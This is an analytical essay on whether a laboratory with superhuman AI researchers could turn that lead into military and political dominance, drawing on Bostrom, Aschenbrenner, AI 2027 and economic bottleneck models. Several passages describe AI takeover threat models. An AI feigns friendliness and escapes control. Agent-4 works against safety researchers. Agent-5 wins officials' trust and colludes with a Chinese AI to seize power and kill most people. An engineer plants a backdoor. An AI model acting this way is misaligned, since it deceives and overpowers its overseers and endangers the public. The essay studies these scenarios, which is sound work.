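# From superhuman AI research to political and military power: how a laboratory's lead could become dominance, and what stands in the way

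## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

A frontier laboratory is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. Some forecasters expect one such laboratory to build AI systems that do AI research better than any human. They expect the laboratory, or its government, to dominate every rival soon afterwards, before the wider economy has changed much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a version of this in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes it month by month.

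*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) calls this view the dominance doctrine, which holds that AI will accelerate both AI research and military technology. AI systems would take over the research that improves AI, so whoever got there first would pull ahead and their lead would keep growing. The same systems would also develop military technology, until their owner could neutralise other countries' defences cheaply and at little risk. Supporters of a rival view, which the paper calls the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work but never to enable one actor to prevail over all the others.

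Most of the dispute is about what happens after AI research speeds up. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists the usual objections: a new weapon may need energy, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence; an armed force may struggle to integrate it with what it already has; the victim may still be able to retaliate; and the secrets may leak. These objections raise the question of whether a single project that has AI systems better than any human at AI research, and keeps them in-house, already holds power or only the means to seek it.

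### Inside the laboratory

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of the people who improve AI systems. It is like a machine shop whose lathes cut the parts for better lathes, except that the AI systems would also design the improvements.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the laboratory that built it, before or instead of release. When a laboratory keeps its best model for itself and sells an older one, outsiders underestimate the laboratory because they judge it by what it sells. *AI 2027* puts the public some months behind what laboratories have internally, and predicts that the same lag will mean a far larger gap in capability once AI does the research.

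Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. Someone who steals a laboratory's weights can run the same model, but if they have far less compute than the laboratory, they can do far less work with it.

The progress multiplier is the number of times faster AI algorithms improve with AI researchers than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 4, progress that would take human researchers a year takes three months. The scenario *AI 2027*, which uses the name "AI R&D multiplier", assumes a value of 4 for a "superhuman coder", 25 for a "superhuman AI researcher" and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Nobody has measured these values.

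The multiplier covers only algorithms. A laboratory with a multiplier of 25 has not made its chip supplier, a missile factory or a defence ministry's purchasing office 25 times faster. Much of the disagreement about dominance is about how far a speed-up in one kind of work spreads to the others.

### Lead

A lead is the calendar time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. *Situational Awareness* also counts leads in months and years. The length of a lead depends on the rival as much as on the leader.

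Suppose a laboratory works for three months with a multiplier of 25. Counting algorithms only, it does what human researchers would do in 75 months. A rival that started level and still relies on human researchers has done three months' work, so it is 72 months, or six years, behind. The leader's models are equally good however the rival catches up, but the time the rival needs to reach their level varies. It needs six years with human researchers, about three months if it automates its own research tomorrow and reaches the same multiplier, and, if it steals the weights, only as long as it takes to copy the files and find the compute to run them.

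A short lead in time can also mean a large lead in capability. Katja Grace (2014) explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. If progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Whether a lead of a given length matters therefore depends on how fast progress is and what the leader can do before the rival catches up.

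### Capability and power

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone gives it the means and permission. Power is the ability to change what happens in the world against the resistance of others. An architect with a brilliant design but no client has capability, but not the power to get the design built. If the building goes up despite objections from the neighbours and the council, whoever pushed it through has power, and that may well be someone other than the architect.

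The computer scientist Ernest Davis used this distinction to criticise Bostrom in a review quoted in another reading-group post, *Superintelligence 8*. He objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program might together outdo the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people with different aims could own the copies. She adds that technologies usually end up spread among different owners like this.

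Power can also exist without unusual capability. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) points out that a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. That person's power comes from their position and the chain of people and machines that carry out their orders.

### Decisive strategic advantage

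Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Grace's summary, he defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The other advantages can include money, territory, allies and armies.

What counts as a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from attack afterwards, including attacks nobody can yet mount. Sotala calls the lower bar a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a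 catastrophic risk to human society, defined as ten million deaths or more. A group with an engineered pathogen and no means of governing anyone might have a major strategic advantage but be far from a decisive one.

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. A project might gain one and choose not to use it to form what he calls a singleton, a single worldwide decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. His historical example is the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s.

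People and states might decline a chance to control the world partly because they avoid large gambles. In a passage that the blog post *Quote of the week* (2014) reprints, Bostrom observes that people do not normally stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that states do not normally stake all their territory on a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Both bets are fair, since 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the average outcome equals the stake. People refuse because the second fortune is worth less to them than the first. If u(x) is the value someone places on holding x, and each further unit adds less than the one before, then 0.5·u(2) + 0.5·u(0) is less than u(1). An AI system might value every further unit as much as the last. It would then be indifferent to a fair bet and would take one even slightly better than fair, including a bet on control of the world.

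People also follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the gain, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on the same chapter, adds two further restraints. Human coalitions fear that a faction unhappy with how a campaign is going will break away or work against it from inside. Conquest also kills people, uses up money and erodes public support. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent system with the advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it.

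### Pimpale's test: ability and will together

Pimpale thinks Bostrom's definition is too broad to apply to particular cases. He proposes that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it can unilaterally stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop its own, and plausibly has the political will to do so.

Both halves of Pimpale's test differ from Bostrom's. The ability half is easier to meet, because an actor doesn't have to be able to take over the world all at once. Pimpale expects AI to advance from human level to far beyond it over months or years, with several projects advancing at the same time. He argues that under those conditions, an actor that can permanently freeze its rivals' technology and keep improving its own will eventually dominate, even without occupying anyone's capital.

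Bostrom treats willingness to use an advantage as a separate question, whereas Pimpale holds that a means its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. He imagines a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a select few who are immune. A terrorist group might find that acceptable but a democracy would not, so the same weapon could give a decisive advantage to the terrorists and not to the democracy. In his view, a decisive advantage can also be gained without war. An enforceable treaty that put advanced AI under one international project, with heavy penalties for countries that defect, would give the advantage to the joint leadership of the countries running it.

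The two halves, ability and will, are connected. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country at the flip of a switch, with no deaths and no damage. Many governments that would recoil from a nuclear first strike might at least discuss doing that. If better technology lets a state use its advantage with less death and damage, it may create the will as well as the ability. A government's past restraint would then be weaker evidence of what it would do next.

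### Who would hold the advantage

In his 2005 essay *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom named a state, an elite group and an individual as possible holders of a decisive technological advantage. For a laboratory with automated research, the possible holders are a state, a company (or a few people within it) and an AI system acting on its own behalf, and each faces different obstacles.

A state has armed forces, courts, taxes and a recognised right to make threats, but it may lack the AI. Unless it runs the project itself, it has to notice what a laboratory has built, take control of it or make a deal, and then persuade its own officials and officers to rely on the result. Grace's summary includes Bostrom's warning that authorities may miss what is going on, for instance because firms and academics resist having their research treated as dangerous. Other states, some with nuclear weapons, are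 also obstacles.

A company has the weights, the compute and the staff who understand them, but it has no army and operates on a state's territory under that state's laws. In the discussion of Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought others were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. A company is also made up of many people, and Bostrom distinguishes the number who work on a project from the number who control it, which can be very small. In *AI 2027*, a committee of company leaders and government officials ends up with that control. Amadori and colleagues mention the possibility of a single engineer gaining the system's obedience by planting a hidden backdoor in it.

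An AI system acting for itself avoids some difficulties that people face. It may have no factions to hold together, and it need not fear a bad gamble as much as a government does. But it starts with no legal standing and under the supervision of its developers, and it depends on machines that others can switch off. Sotala describes several ways it could overcome these disadvantages, not all of which involve escape. Owners might give a system control of a business because competitors were doing so. Or a system might only give advice, but have been right so often that no manager dares go against it.

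Sotala also argues that such a system might act long before it had a decisive advantage. If it expected a rival AI to move first, it might prefer a small chance of success now to an even smaller chance later.

Proponents of the dominance doctrine assume that operators keep control of the AI they build. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates them from proponents of the extinction doctrine, who largely share their expectations about the pace of AI but deny that anyone will stay in control. If a laboratory overtakes every rival and then loses control of its models, the models become the dominant party instead of the laboratory.

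### Advantages that work in the open, and advantages that need secrecy

Pimpale also sorts capabilities by whether they still work after everyone knows about them. Those that do are public capabilities. His example is nuclear weapons, which the owner can announce, and the threat alone may make others back down. He expects that usually only states can hold public capabilities.

A covert capability works only while rivals don't know about it, because once they do, they can neutralise it. Pimpale gives the example of a drone swarm that an AI laboratory has built in secret, which is useful only until the state finds out. Companies and small groups can hold covert capabilities, as states can. Pimpale expects these capabilities to do more harm than overt ones, because the holder can't get its way by threatening to use them and has to actually use them.

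The distinction affects what a laboratory can do with a secret lead. The holder of a covert capability must reveal it to bargain with it, and the other side then starts fixing the weaknesses it exploits. A full-scale test also risks revealing the capability, so the holder may have to act on its predictions alone.

### The routes

A route is one way research capability could yield power. Pimpale lists means that might each be sufficient alone, including drone swarms, cyberweapons, biological weapons, social engineering and a disarming strike on a rival's nuclear forces. The routes below are grouped by the work required rather than by weapon, because many weapons must pass through the same stages. A drone swarm, for example, needs a design, then factories, then a force that knows how to use it, and a government could forbid it at any point. A real attempt at dominance would probably combine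 several routes.

- Better analysis, in which AI helps an existing force to plan, find targets and allocate what it already has.
- Cyber operations, in which AI finds flaws in rivals' computer systems and exploits them.
- Weapons research, which includes the experiments that show whether a design works.
- Production, perhaps through an industrial explosion: growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate.
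- Military adoption, which draws on an armed force's adoption capacity, the money and organisational change it needs before it can use an innovation.
- Nuclear deterrence, where the leader would have to prevent or survive a second strike, the retaliation of a state that has already suffered an attack.
- State authority, meaning the power to direct a laboratory, seize it or lend it the government's own force.
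- Political influence, by which a laboratory, some of its staff or its AI systems could gain a hold on government from inside.

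## How Situational Awareness and AI 2027 get from a laboratory to dominance

The argument in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the story in *AI 2027* both begin with a laboratory that automates its own research. They differ on how long the later steps take and who holds power at the end.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Situational Awareness starts with an automated AI researcher. Copies of it improve AI faster and faster, in what Aschenbrenner calls an intelligence explosion, until the laboratory has superintelligence. He then imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human scientist, inventing new technology day and night.

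*Situational Awareness* expects that if superintelligent AI systems work on weapons, they will quickly make decades of military progress, and perhaps a century's worth in less than ten years. It says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which it puts at 20 to 30 years. These figures are roughly consistent, since at a century of progress per decade, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress. But that pace has to hold for the weapons soldiers have. The historical changes the paper draws on, from horses and rifles to tanks, jets and missiles, were changes in what armies used, and designing the new weapons was only the first step in each.

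Aschenbrenner next expects AI to solve robotics, which would let robot factories multiply and the leader's economy grow by tens of per cent a year. He suggests the leader would then have better weapons and far more of them, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He even expects it to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can launch them. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow this down. But he argues that a decisive advantage needs no godlike inventions, and that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

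In this argument, a country or an alliance holds the advantage. Aschenbrenner says American laboratories have a duty to work with the intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so his argument depends on the advantage passing from laboratory to state. It also depends on secrecy, because he expects China to match American systems if it can steal the algorithms or the weights.

Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner wants it to offer China a deal rather than conquer anyone. The United States would promise non-interference and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept a regime that stops superintelligence from spreading. This arrangement would probably meet Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States could hold back everyone else's technology while improving its own.

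### Years with factories, or months without them

The argument so far involves mass production and runs over years, but Aschenbrenner also makes a stronger claim. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of mere months could plausibly be decisive, and that the first superintelligences might suffice "even before being broadly deployed", through superhuman hacking, limited drone swarms and advanced biological weapons. He hedges this claim with "plausible" and "perhaps", but says it "seems clear" that older armed forces would fall hopelessly behind within years.

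Only the stronger claim, that a lead of months could be decisive, gives a laboratory or its government dominance before the wider economy has changed much. A country whose robot factories build billions of drones has already changed its economy a great deal. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that a lead of years would be decisive, even if a lead of months would not be enough.

The tenfold pace doesn't support the stronger claim either. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of ordinary military progress, which is small compared with the advantage in the Gulf War. For the claim to hold, progress would have to be much faster, or one of the three means would have to work almost on its own. Hacking comes closest, since it needs little besides computers and access to the target's systems, while even a limited drone swarm has to be manufactured.

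One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes is also in tension with the stronger claim. He expects the trailing side to have a big incentive to disable the leader's superintelligence clusters before the leader gains "a sufficient physical advantage", for example by building missile defences or drone swarms. If there is such a period, the leader has superintelligence during it but not yet dominance.

### AI 2027 up to the committee's vote

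Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. In their story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field, ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In late 2026 the US Department of Defense starts buying more help from OpenBrain with cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to defence and security officials. They are most interested in its hacking. One copy is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and the President decides not to nationalise the company for now.

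China then steals Agent-2's weights, and the President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, an early attempt to use the American lead against a rival. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI compute into a hardened site with no outside connections.

Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. The progress multiplier is only 4, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of research slow the work down. By June the multiplier reaches 10. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, and compute still grows at its normal rate. Overall progress is therefore (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast as normal, which they round to about 5.

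The President and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing, and by May they agree that human-level AI is probably imminent. They disagree about what it means, and for now they tighten security. By August they can no longer ignore the speed of progress. Defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack. They make contingency plans to attack Chinese data centres physically and to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25.

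In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a single copy of which is better at AI research than any person, even at human speed. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The compute available for experiments limits the multiplier on algorithmic progress to about 50, so OpenBrain makes about a year of progress every week.

The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and the government responds with an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. The story has two endings, one for each decision.

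### The race ending

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain deploys 400,000 copies of Agent-5 internally in November. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees.

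By December, leading members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military commanders can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access uses it for hours a day. It gains influence by giving better advice than any human and by trading favours, much as a very good lobbyist would. Within a few months, most senior officials trust it as an adviser.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same argument about America in Beijing. The generals overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both countries create special economic zones, where AI systems plan production and governments waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere build factories to Agent-5's instructions. Some of the output is weapons, but most of the new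 capacity is used to build more. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms build-up and replace both countries' AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe they have made peace, unaware that the American and Chinese systems have made a bargain with each other and that Consensus-1 serves those systems' aims. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

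### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain gathers more evidence against Agent-4, shuts it down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning the company's staff can read. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, down from Agent-4's 70.

To protect the American lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to effectively close the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. An enlarged Oversight Committee takes charge, with five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that says how the AI systems should behave. Every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the systems, which makes it hard to use AI to plot against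 the others.

By February 2028 the American system has a multiplier of 200 and the Chinese one 150. American cyberattacks slow China's AI progress by 40 per cent. The President chooses to race for victory over China, and both countries build robot factories and weapons. In July the two AI systems negotiate in secret. DeepCent-2, which has no loyalty to China, accepts the smaller share of space's resources because the American side is stronger. Around 2030, protests in China lead to a bloodless coup with help from drones, and a world government forms under obvious American control.

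America wins in this ending, though its victory depends on a Chinese AI system betraying its owners. It is less clear which Americans have won, because the committee controls the AI systems, and hence the means of force, but lets the 2028 election go ahead mostly fairly. The committee must eventually either give up its power to democratic institutions or use the AI systems to subvert them, and the story leaves open which it does.

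### What has to happen before anyone gains power

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, artificial superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup that month, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". The takeover comes about two and a half years later.

Meanwhile, Agent-5 gains power because people and institutions adopt it. Officials follow its advice, commanders put it into weapons, and investors and workers build the zones. Kokotajlo and colleagues still think December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of keeping control. They expect Agent-5 to get every permission it needs after that, so humans lose control politically well before the robot factories exist. A reader who expects officials to stay suspicious, or commanders to refuse, would put the loss of control much later or doubt that it happens.

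The change in the armed forces is especially abrupt. In 2026 the Department of Defense struggles to integrate OpenBrain's help with data analysis. Two years later the military speeds up the deployment of Agent-5 throughout its forces and the arms industry. AI 2027 attributes this to fear of China and Agent-5's advice, and its forecast for 2028 depends heavily on these being strong enough to speed up deployment this much.

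In AI 2027's "race" ending, America's lead never becomes an American victory. In November 2027 the Oversight Committee believes the decisive moment to beat China has come. By 2029 both countries have huge arsenals of new weapons, and the AI systems are the winners. The lead matters mostly as an argument inside the American government, first for continuing to use Agent-4 and then for refusing China's offer.

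None of this is evidence that events would go this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and they think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. Although they expect AI research to speed up enormously, the route to dominance they found most plausible still relies on a government, an army and a great many factories.

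### Bostrom's sequence and Amodei's country

Bostrom's takeover sequence has fewer people in it. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, it has four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
2. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and sets off an intelligence explosion.
3. It makes a robust long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly and, if need be, escapes human control.
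4. It carries out the plan openly.

Agent-5 follows much the same course, but it never has to escape because its owners give it compute, access and eventually control of the army.

Bostrom's AI needs less help because he assumes it is more capable. He counts an ability, such as developing military technology or making money, as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. An AI with both of these superpowers already has much of what a decisive strategic advantage requires, so the hard part is getting from software in a laboratory to that level.

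The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* emphasizes secrecy, as Bostrom does. It describes an artificial superintelligence that gives nobody cause for concern until it is confident that a first strike would succeed, and it rejects the assumption that governments would have time to respond effectively after deployment. In *AI 2027*, governments have time to respond, but they trust the wrong system.

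In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and runs at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. To illustrate the danger, he imagines a real country of 50 million such geniuses, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one anyone else takes.

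Such a country could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, physical technology, relationship building and statecraft. Amodei thinks that if it chose to, it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by military means or through influence. He thinks the best counterargument is that the geniuses have no bodies, but answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build their own robots. He adds that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. For him, the key question is whether AI systems would choose to seize power.

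Amodei's answer addresses the geniuses' lack of bodies but not their need for permission. They run on machines that others can switch off, unlike the citizens of a real country. AI 2027 applies his phrase "country of geniuses" to OpenBrain as early as June 2027, when the company has Agent-3. Agent-3 falls short of Amodei's definition. Agent-5 exceeds it, but people can probably still switch it off in December.

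### What the authors have revised

In July 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) when they published AI 2027, and that their medians had been somewhat later. The medians were later because the forecasts also gave some probability to much later years. In December they replaced a graph of AI capabilities after finding a mistake in how they had produced the original curve.

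AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind going into 2027, because several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026. A one-month lead leaves very little time to turn better AI into weapons or political control, since the special economic zones in *AI 2027* need most of a year to reach a million robots a month. The new scenario also differs from the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* in how OpenBrain deals with Agent-4 after discovering that it is misaligned.

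The team has since published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about it, describe it as a verified deal between the United States and China that bans runaway intelligence explosions and delays superintelligence until 2040. That date is part of the proposal, not a new forecast. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen calls the present course a "really scary status quo" and argues for spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

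### The steps and their assumptions

The dates below come from the race ending. Aschenbrenner's main claim needs most of the same steps, without the dates.

| Step | Date in *AI 2027* | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over AI research | March to September 2027 | Shortages of compute and diminishing returns slow progress but don't stall it |
| The laboratory stays ahead | All of 2027 | Rivals can't close the gap by theft, by adding compute or by automating their own research |
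| Skill at AI research extends to hacking, weapons design and politics | November 2027 to mid-2028 | The systems can master fields where they get less practice and slower feedback |
| Government comes to rely on the AI | From December 2027 | Officials trust its advice and nobody switches it off |
| Armed forces adopt it | 2028 | Commanders accept weapons without human control, and procurement speeds up |
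| Factories produce robots and weapons in quantity | 2028 | Money, materials, workers and permits are available, and no rival attacks the factories |
| The rival gives way or makes a deal | 2029 | Neither side starts a nuclear war first |
| The leader's government keeps the resulting power | Never happens | The AI obeys its owners |
| Aschenbrenner's shortcut: the first superintelligences suffice before broad deployment | No equivalent | Hacking, limited drone swarms or biological weapons can defeat a rival without mass production, and someone is willing to use them |

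## Whether strategic power can grow without the wider economy

In Aschenbrenner's shortcut, the first superintelligences defeat a rival before anyone has deployed them broadly, so power has to grow before the economy does. Many economists expect AI to raise growth slowly even if the technology keeps improving fast, a view that Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) sets out. Slow growth alone isn't a good reason to doubt the shortcut, because GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, is a poor guide to power. But the economists' reasoning about bottlenecks also applies to weapons and armies.

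### Why the slowest task holds back the total

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, to AI. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve, and that this constraint could prevent explosive growth even when AI automates research.

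The effect arises when tasks complement one another, so that more of one is of little use without more of the others. The usual formula is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a₁·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + aₙ·Xₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, X₁ to Xₙ are the amounts of each task, and the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are "weak links", and the scarcest of them limits total output.

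Take two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ equal to −1. If AI raises the first task from 1 to x and the second stays at 1, then:

Y = (½·x⁻¹ + ½)⁻¹ = 2x/(x + 1)

Output starts at 1 and rises to 1.82 when x is 10 and to 1.98 when x is 100. It never reaches 2, so even unlimited automation of one task cannot more than double output.

The cap depends heavily on the assumptions. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives an elasticity of 0.2 for Charles Jones's model, and at that value unlimited automation of the first task adds only 19 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the cap rises from 2 to 4 if the workers freed from the first task can double the amount of the second.

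Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American data to put dates on the argument. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary and rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had become automated in each year.

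Bayesian Investor objects to the model's assumption of a fixed set of tasks with a long tail that is slow to automate, and expects general-purpose AI to automate that tail much sooner. Coey (2025) adds that a severe bottleneck gives people a strong incentive to find substitutes for whatever is scarce, but admits that code can hardly replace houses. The cap therefore lasts only until someone finds a way around the slow task.

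### Why a cap on output is not a cap on power

An economy growing at an ordinary rate of about 2 per cent a year doubles its output in 35 years. But power is relative to a rival. An army that doubles its effective strength while an equal opponent does not grow stronger gains a two-to-one advantage, and it may not need close to 35 years of general economic growth to do so.

A very small number of goods can also decide a contest, as when the Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb for a small fraction of American wartime output. GDP is a poor measure of what such goods are worth. What a government makes for itself has no market price, so national accountants mostly value it at cost. A code-breaking program that costs $10 million to write therefore counts as about $10 million, whether or not it can read a rival's messages. Baumol's effect makes GDP a still poorer measure, because when a kind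 of work becomes abundant its price falls, and its share of GDP can shrink even as the amount of it grows enormously.

Weak links can even help an attacker. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can do a lot of harm. His example is someone who misuses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

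The two-task formula illustrates this asymmetry. If both tasks start at 1 and an attacker cuts one to 0.1, output falls by 82 per cent, from 1 to 2/(1 + 10), or about 0.18. Improving one task without limit would only double output. However, the victim may repair the damage quickly, and wrecking an economy falls well short of gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, made the main case for separating strategic power from economic growth more than four years before *AI 2027*. He disagreed with forecasters who defined the arrival of transformative AI, or the speed of its development, by how fast the world economy grew. In his view, the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

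Some set of AI capabilities will eventually speed up the economy, and some set could bring about the point of no return, each after its own delay. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who claims the two will happen together bears the burden of proving both that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

He gives several reasons why strategic power might come before economic growth. The skills needed for politics or war may be easier to develop than the skills needed to accelerate a whole economy. New capabilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace many office workers, but a single copy might be worth the price to a political faction that let it direct strategy behind the scenes. Economic growth has to wait for companies to design and test products, build factories and displace established competitors,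 whereas wars are often quicker. And in a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research off the market.

Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not accelerate much until around 1850.

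A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already rising by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought that most of his points still held. European expansion is a limited precedent in other ways too. It took two centuries, and Hernán Cortés's small technological lead was enough to conquer Mexico in two years because he also had tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic to help him.

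Another objection is that AI could be economically useful in many more ways than it could seize power, so economic growth should accelerate first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration in growth might require AI to automate 30 per cent of human tasks, and that by then it could probably do enough to open at least one path to the point of no return. He accepts, however, that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better indicator than GDP.

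This shows that strategic power could come before economic growth speeds up. Kokotajlo says that his arguments are inconclusive, and that the point of no return might instead come years after growth speeds up.

### The case that power has to wait for deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the slow and uncertain spread of earlier technologies. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they distinguish capability from power. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations.

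Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, application and adoption. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is application, and getting law firms to use the tool is adoption. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor split adoption into the time people need to learn a tool and the changes that organisations and laws have to make. They regard the second part as much less predictable. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

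Making a product available doesn't mean people will use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks come from deployment, and that the many steps between a capability and its effects give people many chances to intervene. They don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to change this, because the limits lie outside the systems and better technical design can't remove them.

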